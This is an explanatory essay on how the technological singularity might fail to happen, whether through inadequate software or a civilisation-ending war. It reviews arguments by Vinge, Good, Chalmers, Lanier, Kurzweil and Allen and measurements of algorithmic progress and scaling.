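# How the singularity might fail to happen: inadequate software and civilisation-ending war

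## What would it mean for the singularity not to happen?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future event in which technology produces intelligence beyond the human level, after which people can no longer predict the course of events. The best-known version of the idea comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, and he called it a singularity because our existing models of the world would stop working at that point.

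Vinge's forecast, like several others of the 1990s, started from the steady growth of computing power. Such forecasts also assume that someone will write software that turns this power into intelligence, and that industrial civilisation will last long enough for them to do it. If either assumption fails, the singularity may come late, never, or only after civilisation has collapsed and been rebuilt.

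The word "singularity" is older than Vinge's paper. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that John von Neumann had used it to describe technological progress in general. Vinge used it in a 1983 magazine column, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised it with a 2005 book. By then people meant several things by it. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished a loose sense (ever faster change with unpredictable consequences) from a very strict one (speed and intelligence going to infinity), and settled on a moderate sense in which machines design more intelligent machines, which in turn design still more intelligent ones. This process is also called the intelligence explosion. It helps to use that name for the process and "singularity" for the event Vinge had in mind, since greater-than-human intelligence could arrive without an intelligence explosion.

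Specialists disagree about whether to expect either. The philosopher David Thorstad writes that "a nontrivial minority" of AI researchers endorse the singularity hypothesis. After a journal published 26 commentaries on Chalmers's article, Chalmers counted four wholehearted supporters, about eleven sympathisers, three mild sceptics and about seven outright sceptics in *The Singularity: A Reply*. People who agree to write about a subject are not a fair sample of opinion on it, so these counts show that opinion is divided but not how evenly.

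### Good's argument

The case for an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

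In an earlier version, Good (1962) supposed that engineers had built a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the expense, they could probably build one with the intelligence of a baby, and for a small percentage more, "the baby Newton". They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, and science would develop explosively. Nearly all the difficulty in this version is in building the lizard-level machine, because getting from there to human level only requires paying for more machinery.

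### Hardware, software and algorithms

Hardware is the physical part of a computer, such as the chips that calculate, the memory, and the wiring between them. Its power is roughly the number of elementary calculations it can do per second. Software is the set of instructions the hardware carries out, and an algorithm is the method behind those instructions.

A better method can greatly reduce the number of calculations a task needs. To find one name in an alphabetical list of a million, a program that reads from the top may need a million comparisons. On the same machine, a program that checks the middle name, discards the half that cannot contain the target and repeats this with the remaining half needs about twenty. Researchers call this kind of gain algorithmic progress, and it multiplies with gains in hardware. If chips become twice as fast and a new method needs a quarter of the calculations,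 a laboratory's effective compute, which is its physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, grows eightfold.

The list example overstates how much faster hardware helps, because even the bad search method eventually finds the name. Nobody in 1965 or 1993 had any method for producing human-level intelligence, and a faster machine is little use to someone who does not know what to run on it. Machine learning makes hardware somewhat more useful. People write a procedure for learning and the computer works out the rest from examples, so more hardware allows more learning, but somebody still has to find a good enough procedure.

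### The hardware argument, step by step

Vinge said he based his forecast largely on the hardware trend, and that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The full argument from cheap hardware to an intelligence explosion is as follows.

1. Computing power will go on getting cheaper until an affordable machine matches the human brain.
2. Soon after such machines exist, people will find the software that makes one as intelligent as a human.
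3. Human-level AI will soon lead to AI more intelligent than any human.
4. AI of that kind will design better AI, which will design better AI again, and so on for many generations.
5. Meanwhile civilisation will survive, with its laboratories, chip factories and power stations in working order.

Nobody knew in 1993 how much computing power matches a brain. Vinge described a workshop in August 1992 at which a minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most participants expected parity in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, in which case the machines might have been short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold gap closes in about twenty years and a ten-billionfold gap in about sixty-six. A wrong estimate of the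 brain's power therefore changes only the date of parity, as long as the trend continues. Vinge worried that it might not. If chip designers could not automate their increasingly complex work, performance would level off before the gap closed, so the premise about hardware also depends partly on software.

Inadequate software could keep powerful machines from becoming intelligent ones. In 1993, Vinge expected writing the software to be "a tricky process", with false starts and much experiment. He thought this would delay intelligent machines until hardware was well beyond the power of a brain. Chalmers gave software more weight in 2010, before today's AI systems. He held that it was the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI, that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that hardware trends were therefore a poor guide to when AI would arrive. He would have been surprised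 to see human-level AI within three decades, but he still put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhere over one half.

Chalmers based his confidence on two arguments that don't depend on the hardware trend. The first is that if the brain is a machine whose parts obey physical laws, people will in time be able to simulate it closely, and a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weak point in the evolutionary argument. Intelligence may be so improbable that it evolves only a handful of times in the universe, but any beings who ask how likely it was will live somewhere it did evolve. Its evolution on Earth would then be poor evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. In his reply,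 Chalmers took this doubt seriously enough to rely mainly on the argument from the brain.

If that argument is sound, it counts heavily against a permanent failure of software, but much less against a long delay. Chalmers argued only for human-level AI "within centuries". In replying to his critics, he allowed roughly a century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another for the remaining detail of the brain, and a third for bodies and surroundings. A delay of a century or more would therefore be consistent with his conclusion, though not with Vinge's date.

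Suppose someone does build human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. The explosion still needs two more steps. To get from human level to something higher, Chalmers relied on what he called extendible methods, which are ways of making intelligence that are easy to improve. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since, as he pointed out, better sex does not produce geniuses. Copying a brain into a computer has a similar limit, because past a certain point a more accurate copy is no cleverer. But programmers can usually improve a learning algorithm.

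Chalmers needed a stronger claim to get from there to an explosion, the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, each generation can improve on the last by at least as large a factor, and the gains compound. If it does not, the gains may dwindle. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent. Even if this pattern continues for ever, the total improvement is only about 21 per cent, which is too small to be an explosion.

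Another version of the argument relies on speed alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, supposed in 1996 that computing speed doubles every two years of work by researchers of human ability. Once the researchers are themselves computers, they do the next two years' work in one year, the next in six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed has doubled infinitely many times. As Chalmers noted, this is physically impossible, though a very long run of doublings may be possible. This version does not solve the software problem, because it starts with machines that already do research as well as people.

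The easiest premise to forget is that civilisation survives. Chalmers covered it with the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything, such as a nuclear war, that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. The philosopher Jesse Prinz objected that humans may well destroy themselves by disease, environmental damage or weapons before they reach a singularity. Chalmers answered that this may or may not be so, and was content with the conditional conclusion. An actual forecast also has to include the probability that no catastrophe on this scale happens first.

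Inadequate AI software would not rule out a singularity in Vinge's sense. He listed several routes to greater-than-human intelligence besides a thinking computer: large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that person and machine work as one mind, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought amplifying human intelligence would very likely be easier than building an artificial one from nothing. Chalmers agreed that enhanced brains could start an intelligence explosion but expected the biological core to limit how far it went.

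### Three ways of sorting the failures

The Australian writer Damien Broderick listed futures without a singularity, which he called "the Spike", in his essay *Tearing Toward the Spike* (2000). In some, a catastrophe stops progress. In others, civilisation continues undisturbed, but either technology changes slowly or computers reach human-scale AI and then stagnate.

Vinge's lists omit that last possibility. He had written in 1993 that if people can build a machine equal to a human, there is little doubt that they can build a better one shortly afterwards, and his later scenarios depend on whether they get that far. In April 2005, at a conference of the computing association USENIX, Vinge (2005) sorted the futures by what can happen to exponential growth in hardware. It may continue long enough to produce a singularity, level off and leave programmers with old software for ever, or collapse.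 The collapse he had in mind came from the world's dependence on semiconductors, which an electromagnetic pulse, for example, could destroy, more than from war in general. He added a scenario of ubiquitous law enforcement that did not correspond to any of these hardware trends. He also warned against betting on any single extrapolation, and admitted that a set of scenarios does not cover every surprise.

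At the Accelerating Change conference that September, Vinge (2005) reduced the failures to two causes: software that cannot make use of the hardware, and catastrophe. This is the simplest of the schemes and the easiest to use, because each cause has symptoms that people can look for. It does not address whether an intelligence explosion might fizzle.

Chalmers sorted the obstacles by where the argument fails, so his list covers more. In his structural obstacles, no self-amplifying ability exists, because intelligence has an upper limit close to the human one, humans are not clever enough to build anything cleverer than themselves, or returns diminish. He thought diminishing returns the most serious of these. In his correlation obstacles, an ability does explode, but it is one that few people care about. Machines might become better and better at programming, for example, while their ability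 to solve scientific or social problems hardly improved. His manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, which he divided into lack of will and unfavourable circumstances, such as disasters and resource shortages.

A long failure to find the right algorithms fits awkwardly into this scheme. It would contradict Chalmers's premise that there will be human-level AI before long, but it most resembles the structural obstacle that humans are not clever enough to start the process. Vinge put it first, whereas Chalmers, although he thought software was the main bottleneck, treated it mainly as a reason to measure the timeline in centuries.

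Lack of will includes a deliberate halt to AI development. Chalmers thought motivational obstacles were more likely than any other kind to prevent a singularity, whereas Vinge had argued in 1993 that a ban merely ensures that someone else develops the technology first. A halt differs from inadequate software and civilisation-ending war because people could choose it even with working software and an intact civilisation.

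### What Vinge said in 2007

Vinge's fullest account of how the singularity might fail to happen is *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), a talk to the Long Now Foundation. It describes an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody works out how to write the necessary software. Vinge then sketched three long-run futures that might follow: a return to nuclear confrontation, a peaceful golden age, and a cycle of disasters and recoveries.

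Vinge still regarded the singularity as "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future. The Long Now Foundation's summary, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), calls it simply the most likely outcome, which is a stronger claim. If, for example, there were a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, 30 per cent of a singularity and 20 per cent of everything else, the singularity would be the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, but it would be less likely than catastrophe and less likely than not. Vinge gave no figures, and his statement is compatible with a wide range of them. The summary also says he called the cycle of disasters the most probable of the three long-run futures, but his notes only rank it above the golden age.

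Vinge also placed nuclear war after the failure of software, rather than treating the two as separate ways the singularity might not happen. If software fails and the singularity does not arrive, the old threats of war and environmental damage remain, and he thought a return to mutually assured destruction very plausible in those conditions. Under this Cold War doctrine, each side refrains from attack because the other could destroy it in return. The Long Now summary somewhat obscures the sequence by presenting the three futures as variants of the Age of Failed Dreams.

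The longer the software takes, the more time there is for a war to prevent the singularity. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that each year brings a 0.5 per cent chance of a war that ends technological civilisation. The chance of getting through twenty years is about 90 per cent, and through eighty years about 67 per cent. If software takes sixty years longer than the optimists expect, civilisation faces sixty more years of risk, and a war could end it before programmers solve a problem they would eventually have solved. This reasoning assumes that the yearly risk does not fall in the meantime and that AI development does not add to it.

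### Late, never, or after a collapse

If the hardware argument fails, the singularity may be delayed, it may never happen, or a rebuilt civilisation may reach it much later. Bad software and war could each lead to more than one of these outcomes.

The most modest claim is that the singularity will come later than the trend suggested, because the algorithms took longer to find or because a war destroyed factories and scattered researchers but left society able to replace them. Good's deadline was the end of the twentieth century, which has passed. Yudkowsky's 1996 article forecast the singularity for 2021, and he later marked the article obsolete. Vinge's window runs to 2030. A missed date shows that the forecast was wrong, but the singularity could still happen.

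The singularity will never happen only if something blocks it permanently. Human-level AI might be beyond human ability, or AI might reach that level and stop, with the other routes to greater intelligence also closed. War could also prevent the singularity without killing everyone, if the survivors and their descendants could never rebuild the industry, institutions and knowledge that advanced technology depends on. Ruling it out forever is a very strong claim, though. Vinge's diagrams span tens of thousands of years, and even in his golden age without a singularity, he supposed that the species would at some point become something greater.

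Recovery lies between the two and is the hardest outcome to assess. Chalmers wrote that a nuclear war might set technology back enormously, and elsewhere that global warfare might stop progress entirely. Which of these a given war would do depends on whether the survivors can rebuild. Vinge asked whether full recovery was possible and admitted that "we know almost nothing about such cycles". A singularity after a recovery would be delayed by the time rebuilding took, perhaps centuries, and would happen in a society whose aims and resources nobody can now predict.

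People living through a delay may not be able to tell it from a permanent failure. Vinge imagined elderly enthusiasts in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes, asking where the singularity was. The date alone would not be enough to tell them whether it was still coming. They would also need to know why the software had not been developed and whether more time could solve the problem.

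## Why might software fall short when the hardware is sufficient?

In the Age of Failed Dreams, a future Vinge described in 2007, the failure of software eventually stops hardware from improving too. Hardware had long followed Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That growth depends on customers who pay for each new generation of machines, and in Vinge's scenario they gradually lose their reason to pay.

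### How failing software could stop the hardware

The sequence starts with teams of engineers writing software much as they do now. As machines become more powerful, organisations attempt larger projects to exploit them, and these projects fail more and more spectacularly. Some fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it, and they have to be abandoned. Attempts to automate a whole system are especially dangerous. Vinge noted that human flight controllers occasionally run two aircraft into each other, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point at once.

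Customers who cannot make use of faster machines buy fewer of them, so manufacturers improve chips more slowly. Moore's Law then fails, even though there may be no sign of a physical barrier. Later, basic research in materials science stagnates too, partly because it needed new generations of computers. Progress would then be hard to restart, since improving chips depends on research that itself requires better computers.

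Vinge expected simple and highly regular hardware, such as data storage, to keep improving longest. People would have superb audio-visual entertainment and enormous databases, but no software able to exploit the data properly. Most would not be surprised that human-level AI had not appeared.

The weakest step is the fall in demand for faster chips. Even if AI projects failed, games, films and ordinary business programs could still give people good reasons to buy them, so the sequence works only if software in general stops benefiting from better hardware. In his USENIX talk of April 2005, Vinge also allowed that the sequence might instead begin with hardware designers running out of inventiveness.

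### A logarithmic limit

In the same talk, Vinge proposed a formula for how software might fall behind, which he called "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law" after the joke that anything that can go wrong will. The maximum possible effectiveness of a software system, he suggested, grows in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, meaning its speed, bandwidth and memory. If S is the effectiveness of the software, H that of the hardware and k a constant, then

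S = k log H.

The base-ten logarithm of a number is the power to which ten must be raised to give that number, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. With 1,000 units of hardware, S is 3k. Doubling S requires squaring H, so reaching 6k takes 1,000,000 units and reaching 12k takes a trillion.

If hardware doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold every twenty years, which adds 3k to S each time. Exponential growth in hardware thus produces only linear growth in software effectiveness, at about 0.15k a year. The first doubling of effectiveness takes twenty years, the second takes forty and the third takes eighty.

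Vinge offered neither data nor a derivation for this conjecture, and when he repeated it that September, he introduced it with "maybe" and "perhaps". It is also hard to test, because the formula gives an upper limit on the best software anyone could write, and many bad programs would not confirm that limit.

Vinge did not say how to measure effectiveness either, and the choice matters. If each chess position allows about thirty moves, a program that examines every possible line of play needs about thirty times as much computation to look one move further ahead, so its search depth grows with the logarithm of the hardware. Measured by depth, the program improves slowly, but a few extra moves may be enough to beat an opponent who used to win every game. A logarithmic law for one measure of performance is therefore little help in predicting when a program will pass an important threshold.

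### Brittleness, legacy code and bloat

The computer scientist and virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier argued in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) that software might fail to keep up with hardware. He called it the "Great Shame" of computer science that people don't seem able to write much better software as computers get much faster.

Lanier blamed this mainly on brittleness. Software "breaks before it bends", so a single mistake can stop a whole program, while a comparable mistake would hardly weaken a bridge. Large programs also contain a lot of legacy code, old code that stays in use because other programs depend on it. Because the pieces were written at different times for different purposes, programmers have to deal with many subtle incompatibilities between them. Lanier thought faster chips made this worse, because they pushed companies to release new versions sooner and left programmers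 little time to make things easier for their successors. Meanwhile, programs became bloated and used up the extra speed and memory that the hardware provided.

Lanier's own laptop was an example. Ten years earlier, a program had taken about an hour to index his files for searching. His new laptop was far faster and had far more storage, but indexing took all night. One cause was that disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections that carried data to and from the disks. Another was that, for many algorithms, the work grows faster than the amount of data. If the work grows with the square of the number of files, a machine that is ten times faster and holds ten times as many files takes ten times as long.

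Better programming habits might cure some of this. Lanier asked whether software was unwieldy because of human error or by its nature, and claimed only "metaphorical support", drawn from biology, for the second answer. Germs quickly become resistant to drugs but would take a very long time to evolve into owls, and he suspected that the layers of software that can change quickly also cannot change very much. If so, a learning program might improve rapidly at its own task without ever becoming able to rewrite the operating system beneath it. The analogy does not establish a limit. Lanier said more firmly that he saw no evidence that Moore's Law could outrun these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

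Lanier imagined a future in which hardware keeps getting better but software remains mediocre, until nearly everyone on Earth works at maintaining computers, on "a planet of helpdesks". In Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams, by contrast, bad software destroys the market for chips.

In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) replied that Lanier was romanticising old computers, and invited him to try doing real work on one. He argued that programs respond slowly mainly because users keep demanding that they do more. He said that a $5,000 speech-recognition package in 1985 had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and had poor accuracy, while a $50 package in 2001 had a vocabulary of 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and was much more accurate.

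Kurzweil estimated that the productivity of software development doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled about every year. Over thirty years, at these rates, price-performance would improve about a billionfold and productivity 32-fold. He based the productivity estimate on his own experience, writing that teams of three or four people now achieved in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. But the estimate measures how fast people write programs, and a team could write ordinary programs 32 times faster without knowing how to write an intelligent one.

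Kurzweil proposed to develop the software by copying the methods of the brain. He pointed to Lloyd Watts, who had built working models of more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing, and thought thirty years was a conservative estimate for modelling all of the brain's several hundred regions in detail. On his timetable, hardware able to emulate a brain would cost $1,000 by 2020 and the software would follow around 2030. He also expected self-organising methods such as neural networks to allow more complex behaviour without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logic.

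Kurzweil's best argument that the task was manageable was based on the size of the human genome. The genome contains about 800 million bytes, but he calculated that only 23 million remain once the repetition is removed, less than the size of Microsoft Word. It can still produce a brain with some 100 trillion connections, because it specifies processes that begin partly at random and then organise themselves as a person encounters the world. If he was right, the starting design for an intelligent system could be quite small, but it may still be very hard to find, just as a short password can be hard to guess.

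### The complexity brake

Lanier also doubted that fundamental intellectual achievement was speeding up. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), he questioned whether the exponential trends had any predictive value or whether people were drawing lines through milestones they had chosen themselves. Kurzweil answered that the trends became clearer as he added more points. He said that when one technology levels off, another takes over, as transistors did when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes.

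Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves thought this pattern did not apply to brain science. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), they argued that nobody could create the software for a singularity without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. They used the term "complexity brake" for the way progress slows as scientists look deeper into a natural system and need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They added that breakthroughs come irregularly and sometimes force researchers to reconsider what they thought they had settled. Allen and Greaves supposed that a singularity might occur one day, but thought it would take a very long time.

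The research group AI Impacts broke Allen's argument into steps in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. To have the software by 2045, the date Kurzweil had predicted, people would need to understand the brain in detail, duplicate one, or create an equivalent from scratch, and Allen considered each of these unlikely by then. AI Impacts found too little support in Allen's article to judge whether he was right. Even if progress is slow and much work remains, we can't conclude that researchers will miss a particular date without some estimate of how fast they are progressing and how much is left to do.

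In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil first complained that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book he was criticising, because the article cited only an essay from 2001 and ignored the book's arguments. The genome argument Kurzweil had used against Lanier is a better answer to the complexity brake. A finished brain may be too complicated for anyone to describe in full, but the process that produces it may be much simpler, and an engineer might need to reproduce only that process. Kurzweil has also cited the 43,000-fold speed-up that better algorithms brought to linear programming, a mathematical method for planning, although this is an exceptional case.

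The writer Lincoln Cannon (2011) argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that understanding is unnecessary, because scanning allows people to simulate systems they do not understand. Allen had already argued, in his case against duplicating brains, that a good scan is not enough to complete a model, because the modellers must also know how the parts behave. Copying a brain would thus still require a good deal of understanding, though less than a full theory of cognition would.

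### Training a program instead of writing it

Lanier, Allen and Greaves all assumed that people must know roughly what to put into an intelligent program. Lanier argued that "someone is going to have to write the software that gets the process going", and he saw no evidence that humans could. Similarly, Vinge's first symptom of the Age of Failed Dreams was that software is still created through software engineering. At USENIX in 2005, he had already described an alternative, in which the largest and vaguest software projects close to the singularity would move from engineering to biological models and to programming as "an exercise in training/teaching".

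Most modern AI works this way. For example, it is hard to write rules for recognising handwritten digits, because some people cross their sevens and others write ones that look like sevens. With machine learning, the programmer sets up a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers that start at random values. The computer processes an image of a digit, compares the network's output with the correct answer, and calculates whether raising or lowering each number would reduce the error. It adjusts all the numbers slightly and moves on to the next image. After many repetitions, the network can recognise digits in images it has never processed before, though nobody wrote rules for doing so. A language model learns in a similar way by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a text, so the text supplies the correct answers.

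In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a leading machine-learning researcher, argued that over AI's history, general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods based on human knowledge by a large margin. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, where programs also learned by playing against themselves. Statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract in a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, and neural networks later displaced hand-designed methods in computer vision. Each time, built-in knowledge helped at first, but progress then reached a plateau. Sutton thought that only search and learning seemed able to improve indefinitely with more computation.

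Sutton chose these cases to illustrate his point, so they do not show that every problem can be solved in the same way. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) found that computing power accounted for at least half of the improvement in each of five fields: chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. But that share implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power, so old programs would not necessarily have improved as much on new machines.

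Learning does answer much of the objection. Allen and Greaves thought that people would need a deep scientific understanding of cognition to create the software. Researchers still lack that understanding, yet they have trained systems that translate, converse and write programs. This fits Sutton's view that the contents of minds are endlessly complex and that people should stop trying to build them in by hand.

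However, people still need a good enough learning procedure. Sutton wanted them to build in "the meta-methods" that can discover this complexity. In practice, researchers decide how to arrange the network, what counts as an error, and which examples or feedback to use. If no method they know can produce some ability essential to general intelligence, more hardware will produce larger systems that lack it. Lanier's "unforeseen intellectual achievements" may then still be necessary, though in the form of a better way of learning rather than a complete design for a mind.

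Vinge's complaints about ordinary software still apply to the conventional programs that store the data, connect the processors and carry out a trained system's instructions. He predicted that trained software would waste far more resources than the most wasteful programmers of 2005 did, and that the source of the waste would be harder to find. He also asked whether anyone should trust it where lives were at stake.

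### Scaling laws and usefulness

Since training turns computing power into better performance, researchers can measure how much they get for each increase. They call the resulting formulas neural scaling laws. For a language model, a simple version is

L = L₀ + aC⁻ᵇ,

where C is the computing power used in training, a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments, and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text that was not in its training data. If the model gave the word that actually came next a probability of one half, the loss on that word is about 0.69, and if it was certain of the right word the loss is zero. L is the average over many words. It cannot fall below L₀, because no one can predict text perfectly.

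If b = 0.05, for example, ten times the computing power removes about 11 per cent of the avoidable loss, and removing half of it takes about a million times the computing power. As in Vinge's conjecture, steady progress requires hardware to keep multiplying. But a scaling law describes what happens when people enlarge a particular kind of system, and a better method can produce a better curve. Vinge's formula was a limit on the best possible software, so even a neural scaling law that fits the measurements well can't confirm it.

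A lower loss also doesn't translate directly into a more useful system. If a thousand-word solution depends on one word, a model that raises the probability of the right word from 10 to 90 per cent goes from usually failing to usually succeeding, yet its average loss over the text falls by only about 0.002. A model could achieve the same reduction by predicting spelling and punctuation slightly better, which would hardly make it more useful. Small differences in reliability matter more in long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a hundred steps without a mistake in about 37 per cent of attempts, and raising its reliability to 99.9 per cent per step increases that to about 90 per cent.

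Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, came closer to Vinge's formula in his essay *Three Observations* (2025). He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", chiefly computing power and data. Like Vinge, he gave no unit for intelligence. But he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future, because he believed the economic and social value of each further step in intelligence rises faster than exponentially.

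Whether a logarithmic return is worth paying for depends on that belief. Suppose each tenfold increase in spending adds one point of intelligence. If each point multiplies the system's value by ten, value keeps pace with spending, and if it multiplies the value by more than ten, investors do better the more they spend. But if each point only doubles the value, ten times the money buys twice the benefit, and customers would at some point stop paying for larger machines. The fall in hardware demand that Vinge described could then begin while the software was still improving. Altman offered no measurements to show which of these cases is true, and his company depends on this investment.

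## Has software in fact lagged behind hardware?

Engineers can count the transistors on a chip, but software has no comparable unit, so researchers measure progress in AI software by the computing power it saves. They choose a level of performance, such as a test score, and compare how much computing power developers needed to reach it in different years. If this year's most efficient model reaches the score with a third of the computing power that last year's needed, software efficiency has tripled.

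### One year's growth in effective compute

Researchers measure the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as multiplying two decimal numbers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the total for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth over the last decade at about fourfold a year.

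For efficiency, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a central estimate of about sixfold a year. Effective compute, the product of the two, therefore grows in one year by a factor of

5 × 6 = 30.

A company that kept last year's methods would need 30 times last year's computing power to train an equally good model.

The efficiency figure is much less certain than the figure for physical computing power. The research organisation Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold a year in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. If physical computing power grows fivefold a year, that range implies that effective compute grows between 10 and 250 times a year.

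Chips improve far more slowly. Doubling every two years is about 1.4 times a year, which is below even the bottom of Epoch's range. By this measure, AI software has improved faster than the chips it runs on, the opposite of what Vinge and Lanier feared. But the measure leaves something out, and some of the software improvement depends on the hardware.

### The early studies

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) looked at fields such as game-playing, factoring large numbers and simulating physics. It found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 per cent as much to progress as better hardware, mostly in small steps.

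*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracked how much computation it took to train an image-recognition network to the accuracy of AlexNet, which was far ahead of its rivals in 2012. By 2019, this took 44 times less computation, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

Hernandez and Brown thought their 44-fold figure might strongly understate algorithmic progress, because it measures progress only after somebody has reached a chosen level of performance and leaves out whatever made that level possible. If they had compared AlexNet with a brute-force search for a program that recognises images, the gain would have been astronomically large. Similarly, nobody can measure how quickly the compute needed for human-level AI is falling until somebody has built it. Rapid algorithmic progress is evidence that researchers are good at achieving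 known abilities with less compute, but only indirect evidence that they will discover how to produce those AI still lacks.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The computing power needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew nearly threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold over the whole period. However, developers were enlarging their training runs while improving their methods, so it is hard to say which caused a given improvement. Epoch AI reports an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the 95 per cent interval around the threefold estimate runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

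### Putting many tests on one scale

Any single test is useful for only a few years. Early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100 per cent, and in both cases the scores hardly distinguish between them. Ho, Denain and colleagues got round this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and assumed that

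score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α describes how steeply scores rise on that test. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the actual scores. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link them.

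To separate software from hardware, they assumed that

C = k log F + b,

where F is the training compute, k is the amount of capability that extra computing power buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b never changed, this would have the same form as Vinge's logarithmic formula. In fact, b rose by about 0.297 units a year among the leading models. To estimate k, the researchers used three families of LLaMA models from Meta, because the models within each family differ in computing power but share the same training recipe. The average was 0.168. The yearly saving in computing power is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

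The result depends heavily on k, because if extra computing power adds little capability, better software has to account for more of the observed improvement. The LLaMA 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a saving of about fourfold a year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.12 and about twentyfold. Across the three families, the plausible range runs from no saving to fiftyfold. When the researchers followed the models with the best algorithms at each date, whether or not these were the most capable, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

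The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year. With computing power held fixed, better software would have added about 0.3 units a year. By the researchers' conversion, a rise of 0.55 units corresponds to tasks that take a skilled person about 7.6 times as long.

### Catching up and leading

Matching last year's best model is easier than surpassing it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, measures how quickly the training compute needed to match existing models falls. For each of a range of scores on an index of ten tests, it tracks the least compute that had been enough to reach that score by a given date between 2023 and 2025. The median reduction across scores was 16-fold a year. An average that gives more weight to scores with better data was nearly 60-fold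 a year.

The Chinese company Alibaba released two of its Qwen models about seven and a half months apart. The later one needed roughly a tenth of the training compute and scored better.

The results for individual levels are erratic, ranging from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. One critic suggested that two unusually wasteful models, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, had inflated the average. According to MIRI's full post and the discussion below it, when the author removed both models, the average fell to 44-fold, the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the method overestimated progress, because developers increasingly train their models to do well on the tests. Newer models also use more computing power for each answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. The author's overall estimate for catch-up progress was twentyfold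 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 200-fold.

Catching up is so fast partly because of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities and needed 3 per cent of the computing power, not counting the computing power used to train the larger model. Distillation spreads an ability quickly once somebody has it, but it cannot produce the first model at a new level, so the slower rate at the frontier matters more for the arrival of human-level AI.

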